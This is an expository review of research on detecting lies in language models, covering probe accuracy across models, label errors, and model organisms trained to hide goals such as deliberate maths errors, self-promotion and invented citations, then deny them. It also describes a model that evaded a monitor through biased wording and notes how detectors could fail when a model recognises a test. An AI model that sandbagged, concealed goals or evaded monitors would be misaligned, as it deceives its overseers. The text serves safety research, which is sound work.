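The last column shows the risk of testing only one popular model. A researcher who tested only Llama would have concluded that the judge was useless, though it reached at least 0.85 on 27 of the 31 models. The ranking of the two probes also varies by model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did better on 21 models, worse on eight and equally well on two, so a comparison on one randomly chosen model would have about a one in four chance of ranking the other probe higher.

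Each probe's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.075 between models. With about 5,000 answers per model, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.006, or 0.013 if answers that share instructions are correlated as assumed earlier. Nearly all of the variation therefore comes from real differences between models, and illustrative values of σ_b like 0.10 are fairly close to the observed value.

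Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe averages 0.84 across models, with a margin of 0.03 if the models are independent, which is a fairly precise estimate of the average. But the 95 percent range for another model from the same population runs from about 0.69 to almost 1, so the probe could be poor or excellent on that model. Testing more models would make the average more precise but would hardly narrow this range.

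Part of the difference is related to the models' capability. Cooney and colleagues ranked the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. With about 30 models, these estimates are imprecise. The lowest is compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.7.

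The trend makes an average over models hard to interpret, because the average depends on which models researchers include. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe averaged 0.88 on the 11 models with an index above 40 and 0.79 on the ten with an index below 20. The more capable models are also mostly newer and differ in training, so the trend doesn't show that capability itself makes lies easier to detect. Researchers can't safely assume that the trend extends to the most capable commercial models, whose weights are not public. Cooney and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar probes did poorly on one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

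### When the detector works on every model

On all 31 models, both probes clearly beat guessing. To see what such a clean sweep implies, suppose a detector works on a share p of all models. The chance that it works on k independent models is pᵏ. Setting this to 5 percent, as for a run of prompts without errors, gives the lowest share that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

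p = 0.05^(1/k).

If a detector succeeds on all eight models tested, this shows that it works on more than 69 percent of models. Success on all of 13 models shows that it works on more than 79 percent, and success on all of 31 shows more than 91 percent. Showing that it works on more than 95 percent would take 59 models without a failure.

These figures depend on how accurate a probe must be to count as working. With a threshold of 0.80 balanced accuracy, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe worked on 24 of the 31 models, and the lower limit drops from 91 to 62 percent. With a threshold of 0.90, it worked on only seven.

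Neuroscientists have developed this approach for results that vary between people. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, test for an effect separately in each participant and estimate the share of the population that would show it, correcting for false positives. If each test has a 5 percent false positive rate and ten of 20 people test positive, the best estimate is (0.50 − 0.05)/0.95, or 47 percent. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, calculate that four positives out of five people, six out of ten, ten out of 20 and 22 out of 50 all support a population share of at least about 25 percent. They note that the method also applies to deep neural networks, with models in place of people, but that it cannot be used with only one participant.

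### Related models

All these calculations treat models as independent draws, but models from one developer often share training data, architecture and training methods. A peculiarity that makes a detector work or fail on one model may therefore do the same on the others. Of Cooney and colleagues' 31 models, 22 come from three developers: 11 from Alibaba's Qwen family, six from Google's Gemma and five from Zhipu's GLM.

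*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Two related Llama models did so 97 percent of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8.

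Counting developers only partly solves the problem, though. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models' mistakes were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

Some wrong options are popular with all models, so raw agreement can make two models look more alike than they are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this using the answers of other models. They compared 38 models in 703 pairs and computed their intervals by resampling whole models, because two pairs that share a model are not independent. They measured how alike two models were by how much better the models' free-text answers compressed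 together than separately, after allowing for how often each character occurred. On a scale with a maximum of 1, agreement beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even quite different models shared some mistakes.

This evidence is indirect, because two models can fail the same exam questions without a lie probe failing on both. Cooney and colleagues' scores allow a direct check. For Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, models from the same developer were no more alike in balanced accuracy than models from different developers. For the "Did you lie?" probe, the correlation within developers was about 0.3, which would make the 31 models about as informative as 12 independent ones. Nine developers are too few to estimate either correlation well, but the difference suggests that the information lost by using related models varies with the detector,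 much as the information lost by repeating a question does.

The problem is more serious with model organisms, which researchers usually make by fine-tuning (further training) an existing base model. Hollinsworth and colleagues made all eight of their organisms by adding small sets of extra weights to the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, whose own weights stayed fixed. Cooney and colleagues built their 13 on that model and its predecessor. If a base model represents its own beliefs unusually clearly, all the organisms made from it may do so too. Training a separate probe for each organism does not remove this dependence, because the activations still come largely from shared weights.

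The table shows what a perfect score would prove in each test, first with every model counted separately and then with one unit for each base or developer:

| Models tested | Lower limit, every model independent | Independent units in the strictest count | Lower limit, strictest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 organisms | 69% | 1 base | 5% |
| 13 organisms | 79% | 2 bases | 22% |
| 31 models | 91% | 9 developers | 72% |

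The strict count is too low for a claim about one base model. A study of whether a probe can detect various hidden goals trained into Qwen3.6-27B can reasonably treat the eight organisms as eight observations. For a claim about language models in general, the effective number of observations lies somewhere between the two limits, and adding a ninth organism on the same base would do little to narrow that range.

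Conclusions about types of probe can also rest on a single family. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested sabotage detection on nine models from three families. On Kimi K3, two probes that read many tokens and layers at once had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a linear probe. On the larger models of the other two families, the AUROCs of all four types of probe were within 0.05 of one another. The large advantage of the more complex probes therefore comes from one of the nine models.

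### The case for studying few models closely

Some of psychology's most durable results come from studies of very few people. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by experimenting on himself, and that vision studies often report two or three observers. Because people remember the successes, Smith and Little don't claim that every small study was sound. They argue that an experiment with thousands of trials per person tests its hypothesis separately in each person, so three participants amount to three replications. *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks* follows this design, with five or six people per experiment and 5,940 trials per person.

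Averaging over people can hide an effect. Smith and Little simulated four participants with 400 trials in each condition, varying how many had an effect. Testing each participant separately detected the effect more than 90 percent of the time in those who had it. A test of the group average was comparably sensitive only when all four had the effect. If even one did not, its chance of detecting anything fell to about 30 percent. An average over models could mislead in the same way if a detector worked on some and failed on others.

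Lie probes fit this design well. Each model already gets its own probe, just as neuroscientists can train a decoder on one person's scans and test it on later scans of the same person. Fatigue and memory of the previous prompt don't affect a model's trials, as they can a person's. A developer about to release a model may also care only about that model, in which case the variance between models drops out of the formula. In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts on one model give a standard error of 0.013 for probe accuracy on that model, but 0.101 for average probe accuracy over all models.

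A single model is enough to show that something is possible, or to refute a claim that a method works on every model. But Smith and Little accept that estimating a property of a population requires many participants. "This method detects lies in language models" is a claim about a population of models, unless it means only that detection is possible.

Vision scientists can generalise from three observers partly because careful measurements differ little between people and precise theories predict what each person should see. Lie probes have neither advantage, since their balanced accuracy varied by about 0.3 across models in Cooney and colleagues' experiment, and no theory predicts it for an untested model. Goyal and colleagues found that giving a probe access to hidden layers added 0.21 to its AUROC on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. They warn that if regulators based a rule about how much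 access auditors need on one model, it could be wrong for others.

Smith and Little also recommend more participants when observation changes the behaviour under study. Cooney and colleagues raise the similar possibility that a capable model might recognise a lie-detector test and lie more detectably there than in ordinary use. More prompts from the same test would not reveal this difference, and more models would help only if some of them did not react to the test.

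The defence of a one-model study also expires when the developer updates the model. Cooney and colleagues tested five pairs of earlier and later versions, training new probes for each:

| Earlier and later version | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B and 3.6 27B | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B and 3.6 35B | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.86 |
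| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 0.72 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.84 |

For Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, the typical change was about 0.07, compared with the 0.105 expected between two unrelated models. An old result is therefore only a weak guide to the new version. These changes occurred even though the team retrained the probes. A developer who kept the old probe weights would also risk the update having moved the direction the probe relies on.

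Even narrow fine-tuning can make a probe less accurate. When Qwen 3.5 27B was prompted to conceal that it knew the user's gender, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. It did much worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to do the same thing, which suggests that the training, not the kind of lie, caused the drop.

After an update, the developer has to collect and label new answers, because the new version may know different facts and lie on different prompts. An 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the classifier's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent requires about 680 independent prompts per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same prompts. An outside auditor may not know that a new test is due. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so two rounds of an experiment under one model name may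 have tested two different models.

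## What if the examples labelled as lies are not lies?

Testing more prompts, kinds of lie and models makes an estimate more precise, but it does not help if the answers that researchers label as lies are not lies. Anyone can check whether a simple statement is false, but whether it is a lie or a deception depends on what the model believed and intended. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined several datasets used to test deception detectors and concluded that researchers lack examples they can label with enough confidence.

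### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which an agent acts because of how the action will affect someone else's beliefs. A bluffing poker player does this, whereas an opossum playing dead is following an instinct. A strategic deceiver is more dangerous because it could also adapt its behaviour to pass safety tests.

The first problem Smith and colleagues raise is that a learned reflex can look like strategy. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this concealment, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher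 wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes too. If the model kept using harsher wording after it believed this no longer worked, the wording would probably be a habit.

The second problem is role-play. MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay honest under pressure, includes a prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. MASK counts this as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but an actor who speaks false lines is not lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several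 Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have drawn attention to the prompts' artificiality.

Third, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini did not return to its usual identity when told to stop role-playing. It did so only after persistent questioning with strong evidence, or prompts resembling jailbreaks. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was only obeying its instructions, but rejected this because it dropped the role easily when it had been told to "pretend" to be Qwen. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because an instruction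 to pretend also implies that the pretence can end.

Labels can also miss real lies. In another MASK example, an assistant at a church with a rodent infestation admitted that the staff knew about it, but invented reassuring details, including a pest control company. MASK counted the reply as honest because it checks only whether the reply contradicts one chosen fact, in this case that the staff knew.

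### The arithmetic of wrong labels

If a tenth of the labels in a test set are wrong, a detector that classifies every answer correctly will have a measured accuracy of 90 percent. Whether a larger test set helps depends on why the labels are wrong.

If the errors are random, as when an annotator occasionally presses the wrong key, the measured accuracy follows from the true accuracy a and the error rate e:

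measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

The term (1 − a)e covers answers on which the detector and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a detector that is truly 90 percent accurate scores 82 percent. Researchers who know the error rate can recover the true accuracy: (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.90. Label noise means they need about 2.6 times as many prompts for the same margin of error, but the estimate still approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. More examples can also compensate for random errors in training labels.

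Labelling errors that follow a rule are more serious than random ones. Suppose researchers label an answer a lie if it is false and the prompt told the model to deceive, and every answer to such a prompt is false. Half the answers get the label, but a fifth of those are harmless role-play, so a tenth of all labels are wrong. A detector that responds only to the instruction will still match every label. The table shows measured accuracies with 95 percent Wilson intervals.

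| Test answers | Perfect lie detector | Detector of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% (83–94%) | 100% (96–100%) |
| 1,000 | 90% (88–92%) | 100% (99.6–100%) |
| 10,000 | 90% (89.4–90.6%) | 100% (99.96–100%) |

The instruction detector classifies 90 percent of answers correctly, but with the existing labels it scores higher than the perfect lie detector at every sample size, and larger tests only make its lead look more certain. A search over layers would also select it. The scores don't show that the labels are wrong. Researchers could distinguish the two detectors by examining the answers on which they disagree, which here are the role-play cases. A hundred of those with reliable labels would be more useful than 10,000 more answers labelled by the old rule.

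Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on instructed lies, which have labels of this sort. However, some models ignored the instruction, which weakens the link between instruction and label.

Cooney and colleagues found signs of label errors in the wrong-choice set of Liars' Bench, which labels an answer as a lie if the model changes it for a user with a harmful purpose. They had a model that does not refuse hazardous questions check the answer key for Llama-3.3-70B's transcripts. It disagreed with the key for 13 percent of the answers labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. A wrong key does not necessarily make a label wrong, because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes. But the higher rate among supposed lies suggests that Llama sometimes changed its answer because it was unsure, rather than to mislead the user.

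The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate if the mislabelled answers are otherwise typical of the group they belong to. If a share α of the supposed lies are honest and a share β of the supposedly honest answers are lies, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − 0.5).

Even if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would still score about 0.77 on this set. Goyal and colleagues' probe scored 0.49, so label errors of this kind could have made the probe look worse than it is, but they cannot fully explain its low score.

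### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around these problems and consider them useful but insufficient. The simplest is to look for statements the model knows to be false and ignore its intent. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but researchers still have to decide whether fiction counts as false and whether the prompt has changed the model's belief.

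Another way to label examples is to use the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But this method labels a deceptive answer as honest if the model doesn't write about the deception. A probe trained on these labels may learn to detect written mentions of deception, and would then fail on a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

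Researchers can also try to train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. But ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and may only teach it to give certain answers without holding the belief. A more promising technique is to train the model on many invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. According to Smith and colleagues, this sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers still need to check whether it worked. If they also train the model never to reveal the belief, they can't check simply by asking it.

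Researchers can also study deception that arises without prompting, for instance in AI agents that carry out long tasks, and compare what the agent says with what it does. An agent might delete a file and then report that the file never existed, while a chatbot takes no actions that could contradict its words. Such cases are rare, however, and often have several possible explanations. The last option is to train the detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but without confirmed examples of strategic deception nobody can test whether it has.

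They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards bluffing, and one of them gets the lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. But in a game such as Werewolf, where some players have a secret role, a detector could help by recognising the role without detecting any lies.

### Do trained models hold the beliefs they deny?

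A model organism that denies a hidden goal lies only if it believes it has the goal. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them.

For three families of models, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The models in one of these families do badly on tests unless the prompt contains a password. Their developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

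Three other families had better evidence, but Cooney and colleagues thought a learned pattern could still explain it. In one, the model gives hints that uniquely identify a secret word, though it never says the word and the word never appears in the training data. Rejecting this as proof of belief sets a high standard. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour, and by that measure the hints are at least some evidence of belief.

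The remaining family had the strongest support. Its models act as if the user were of a particular gender but deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues tested whether the belief carried over to tasks unlike those in training, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier model trained to believe that the user was male treated the user as male in 49 percent of cases. Cooney and colleagues' models treated the user as the intended gender in 60 percent of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78 percent when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

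The difference may overstate the improvement, because the newer models write out their reasoning and the count includes assumptions that appear only in that reasoning. The 49 percent may also partly reflect a tendency to assume that users are men, since another earlier organism, trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed a man 23 percent of the time. But even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100 percent, because the user's gender was relevant to the questions but not always needed to answer them. The 78 percent is therefore evidence that the belief influences new tasks, but it does not mean that 22 percent of the model's denials are honest.

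Cooney and colleagues also checked individual answers, and counted a denial as a lie only if the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so the models might have learned to write it without holding the belief. The translation test and similar tests were meant to address this doubt.

The base model also matters. Most earlier model organisms use Llama-3.3-70B, which answers questions about itself unreliably. Before it was trained as a model organism, it answered that it had a hidden objective but not a secret one. When asked about four behaviours it had never been trained to show, it falsely answered that it had them 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, compared with at most 2.5 percent for two Qwen models. If a model's answers about itself are this unreliable, a false denial may be an error rather than a lie.

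### Proving a belief is already lie detection

To test a lie detector on hidden beliefs, researchers need models known to hold such beliefs. But any method that can show a model holds a belief it denies is itself a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. The test can include only lies that some method already exposes. The measured detection rate may be correct for those lies and far too high for others, and collecting more lies of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

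Cooney and colleagues reduce the problem by confirming the model's belief from its reasoning and looking for the lie in its visible answer, which does not reveal the belief. This still favours any detector with access to the reasoning. It may also help other detectors, if beliefs that a model writes down are easier to find in its activations, but nobody has measured how large that effect is.

Researchers who train a belief into a model know which belief they tried to implant, but they cannot assume that the training worked. Checking whether the model holds the belief requires the same methods as before.

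The 2017 brain-scan study had a similar weakness. Nobody can observe a suicidal thought from outside, so the label "ideator" must have depended on what participants disclosed. The marker was meant for patients who hide such thoughts, but anyone who hid them from the researchers could not have been in the ideator group. If any of these people were among the controls, a classifier that correctly identified them would have been marked wrong. Recruiting 10,000 people in the same way would have given a precise estimate of accuracy for people who disclose their thoughts, but it would not have tested the classifier on people who hide them.

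Researchers who study people can wait for evidence of whether someone lied. For example, they could scan patients who deny suicidal thoughts and see which of them later attempt suicide, although many people with such thoughts never do. A language model in a test usually produces only text, so there may be no later event to show whether it lied. However, researchers control the model's training and can question it in thousands of contexts.

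### Aiming at falsehood instead of deceit

Hollinsworth and colleagues reply to Smith and colleagues by aiming their probes at known falsehoods, whatever the model's intent. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search the model has just run.
- The model says it consistently once the researchers remove whatever pressure led it to say the opposite.
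- The model performed well in training that required it to absorb the fact.

This removes the need to separate strategy from reflex when the model knows its statement is false. The other problems remain to different degrees. The second ground assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes, an assumption Smith and colleagues question. The third assumes that good performance in training requires a belief, but a reflex might be enough.

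The labels in the FIBS collection, the training data for these probes, rest mainly on the first ground and on well-known facts, so a reader can check most of them from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 judge random samples from every family of transcripts. From its judgments, they estimate that 0.74 percent of labels are wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 0.57 to 0.99 percent. Random errors at that rate would lower a perfect detector's measured accuracy by less than one percentage point.

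The figure measures disagreement with another model's reading of the text, so it would miss any mistake that the judge shares with the original labels. The judge's instructions also assume an answer to the role-play question by stating that a role never makes a false assertion truthful. The estimate applies only to the transcripts left after an earlier round of checks removed more than half of the initial 455,899, and those were probably the clearer cases.

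Another problem is that other models or fixed templates supplied nearly all the answers in FIBS. The subject model, whose activations the probe reads, is therefore usually processing a false statement it did not write. The label can be right about the statement even though the subject model did not lie. Good results on lies that the subject models did tell suggest that the probes learned something relevant, but the 0.74 percent figure is not evidence of this.

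*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* samples five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, and drops questions on which these answers disagree with the facts. It treats the remaining answers as the model's "default belief" and counts anything that contradicts them as a lie, even in role-play. By this rule, Gemini lies when it says it is Qwen. Cooney and colleagues would call this a lie only if Gemini still believed otherwise while saying it. The paper's definition gives clear labels, but a probe's success on them shows only that it can recover what the model would normally say.

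Uncertain labels also make a detector's failures hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did poorly on a model organism trained to answer English mathematics questions wrongly and deny doing so. The team suspects that the model did not believe, while under questioning, that it had this habit. When they added an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The example may have reminded the model of its habit, or the probes may have reacted to the wrong answer it contained. Cooney and colleagues, who built the organism, found that models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new mathematics questions, which suggests that the model did hold the belief. If researchers question the labels only when a detector fails, they can explain away any failure, so they need to decide which models hold the belief before they see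 any scores.

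## Can a probe show that a model is hiding a goal?

The answer depends on how much a lie detector has to show. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that it can provide one clue among several, from a strong hope, that it can establish with high confidence what a model believes. One argument for settling for the weak hope is that developers mainly want to prevent harm, whatever a model believes. A model could also have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and would then deny it honestly. The argument for the strong hope is that a model that pursues a goal across many conversations without getting caught probably has to know about the goal in most of them. Evidence of that knowledge would be more useful than evidence of one harmful action, which might be a mistake that never recurs.

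How accurate a detector must be for the strong hope depends on how likely the hidden goal seemed beforehand. Suppose a detector flags a share t of the models that hide a goal and a share f of the models that don't have it. If an auditor first put the chance of a hidden goal at b, the chance for a model that passes is

b(1 − t) / [b(1 − t) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might flag 40 percent of the models that hide the goal and 10 percent of those that don't. If an auditor initially puts the chance that a model hides the goal at 10 percent, a pass lowers it only to 7 percent. To lower it to 5 percent with the same false positive rate, the detector would have to flag 57 percent of the models that hide the goal. If the auditor started at 50 percent, the detector would have to flag 95 percent of them.

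### Thirteen organisms

Cooney and colleagues' 13 model organisms have seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Each one steers users away from requests that could harm animals, flatters anyone who seems to be an Anthropic researcher, invents citations about AI safety, promotes itself over other models, assumes the user is a woman, assumes the user is a man, or makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics. The team trained each kind on both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, except for one that did not lie consistently enough on Qwen 3.5.

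To make each model organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, had another model make small corrections, and trained the base model to give the corrected answers without the prompt. They then asked each organism 40 to 78 questions about its own behaviour, along with control questions it could answer honestly, such as whether it knew the user's age.

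The table gives median results for the three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

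Cooney and colleagues conclude that the "Did you lie?" probe kept the most signal. This holds for balanced accuracy, but the two probes have the same median AUROC, so the difference may lie mostly in their thresholds. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 9 percent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 percent, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best threshold would raise its balanced accuracy to 0.68.

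A judge that read the organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had kept only denials whose reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The other detectors failed for different reasons. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the unrelated questions could not detect this kind of lie even when it was prompted. When the untrained Qwen 3.5 27B was prompted to conceal the user's gender, their balanced accuracies were 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing. The "Did you lie?" probe got worse only after training.

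Real hidden goals could be harder to detect. The team did not train its model organisms to evade detectors, and no outside team can match the amount of training that a leading developer gives a model. The organisms also learned by imitating a prompted model, so their lies may resemble prompted lies more than they resemble the lies of a model that developed a goal by accident. Cooney and colleagues think the strong hope is well out of reach but the weak hope is still plausible.

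### Eight organisms, better results

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on the Qwen 3.6 27B versions of seven of the same organisms, and on an eighth they made. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last question and answer. They trained a separate one for each organism on the FIBS collection.

They also tried a method without a probe. After each denial, they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the organism assigned to "no", which would admit the lie, and "yes", which would deny it. Even if the organism always answered "yes", the probabilities could still help distinguish lies from honest answers if "no" was more probable after lies. The table shows how both methods performed when the organism's reasoning was left out.

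| What the organism conceals | AUROC, probe | AUROC, own probabilities | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| An animal welfare agenda | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
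| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Deliberate errors in mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The last two columns use thresholds that flag at most 2 percent of each organism's honest answers. The probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, but at these thresholds it caught a median of only 40 percent of lies.

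The organisms' own probabilities did about as well as the probe. Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.91, and each was better on four organisms. An auditor who can see a model's output probabilities might therefore learn as much from one follow-up question as from a probe. But in the tests of AI agents, the best probe flagged more sabotage than the agents' own probabilities did. The follow-up question might also work less well on a model trained specifically to answer that it had told the truth.

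The mathematics organism may have been difficult because it tends to reason that it "is trained to" underperform, while other organisms reason that they do or know something. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's median AUROC was 0.94, higher than the probe's, but it detected only 6 percent of the mathematics organism's lies.

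Including an earlier example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation raised the probe's AUROC on all eight organisms. For instance, it rose from 0.81 to 0.93 on the organism that assumes the user is a woman and from 0.91 to 0.99 on the one that invents citations. An auditor can add such an example only for a goal they already suspect, because they need a request that triggers the behaviour.

### A goal for some users only

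The eighth organism is the Bird Labs model. It recommended the company 158 times out of 159 when enterprise customers asked about AI chips, but never when free users asked.

The probe flagged nearly all of the model's denials to enterprise customers but hardly any of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that could be said to believe it has no hidden goal. This explanation fits the training, which kept the model's behaviour towards free users close to that of the original model.

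If they are right, the denials to free users are sincere and the probe is right not to flag them. But the model would start promoting Bird Labs if someone changed one line of its system prompt. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user could get correct readings and still wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal. Even a perfect lie detector shows only what a model believes in the contexts tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this limit and say that auditing models before release will require a better understanding of personas.

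### Why the two studies disagree

The studies share seven kinds of organism but differ in almost everything else.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 13, on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B | 8, all on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| Best probe | Reads one layer at one token | Reads six layers and many tokens |
| Training data | The organism's own true and false answers about which country a city is in, each followed by "did you lie?" | 163,016 transcripts, mostly written by other models |
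| Questions about the goal | 40, 50 or 78 per organism | 51 to 99 per organism |
| Lies kept | Those where the reasoning shows the goal | Those where the reasoning shows the goal |
| Honest answers | Answers to control questions | Denials of the other organisms' goals |
| Main measure | Balanced accuracy, with a threshold set on ordinary requests | AUROC |

The different measures make the gap look larger than it is. Catching 40 percent of lies while flagging 2 percent of honest answers gives a balanced accuracy of 0.69, close to the 0.65 of Cooney and colleagues' best probe. A looser threshold would raise that figure, to about 0.83 for a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 if its scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. But the auditor could only reach 0.83 by knowing where to set the threshold.

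Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probes by AUROC on the seven shared kinds of organism. Their probe had a median of 0.94, against 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The design of their probe explains a large part of the difference. When they trained simple linear probes on single layers with their own data, the medians were 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers. The rest could come from the training data, the questions or the base models, which they did not test separately.

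The probe's lead could also come from the organisms' reasoning, which Hollinsworth and colleagues left in the conversation for this comparison. They had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the goal, so their probe may have picked up traces of that text. On the two gender organisms, it averaged 0.95 with the reasoning present, against about 0.83 for the "Did you lie?" probe. With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, it averaged 0.82. On the four organisms that conceal an agenda, flattery, invented citations or self-promotion, removing the reasoning made no difference, and their probe still led by about 0.17.

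The later study makes the weak hope more credible, because a better probe found more of these lies. It provides much less evidence about how often such a probe would work on new models. If success means an AUROC of at least 0.9, the probe succeeded on five of eight organisms, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 24 to 91 percent. That range applies only to similar organisms on the same base model.

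An auditor also needs a verdict on the whole model, and adding up the scores of many answers does not reliably give one. The Bird Labs organism's apparently sincere denials to free users stood out from its honest answers about other goals more than the mathematics organism's lies did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.63. An auditor who compared the two by this measure would suspect the Bird Labs organism more, and asking more questions would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. Counting the answers above a strict threshold ranks the two correctly, but only narrowly, with 2 percent for the Bird Labs organism and 5 percent for the mathematics organism.

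### Claims about conscious experience

Some researchers have used activations to check what ordinary models say about themselves. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focus, then asked what they were experiencing, if anything. Each model claimed some experience in 66 to 100 percent of its 50 runs. After control prompts, such as one to write about Roman history, six of the models almost never did. Claude 4 Opus claimed experience in every run even when the researchers asked the question without any preparation.

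To test whether such claims were role-play, Berg and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components called features, each with a label such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty". They steered the model, meaning they strengthened or weakened these features while it was writing, and did not train a probe to read them.

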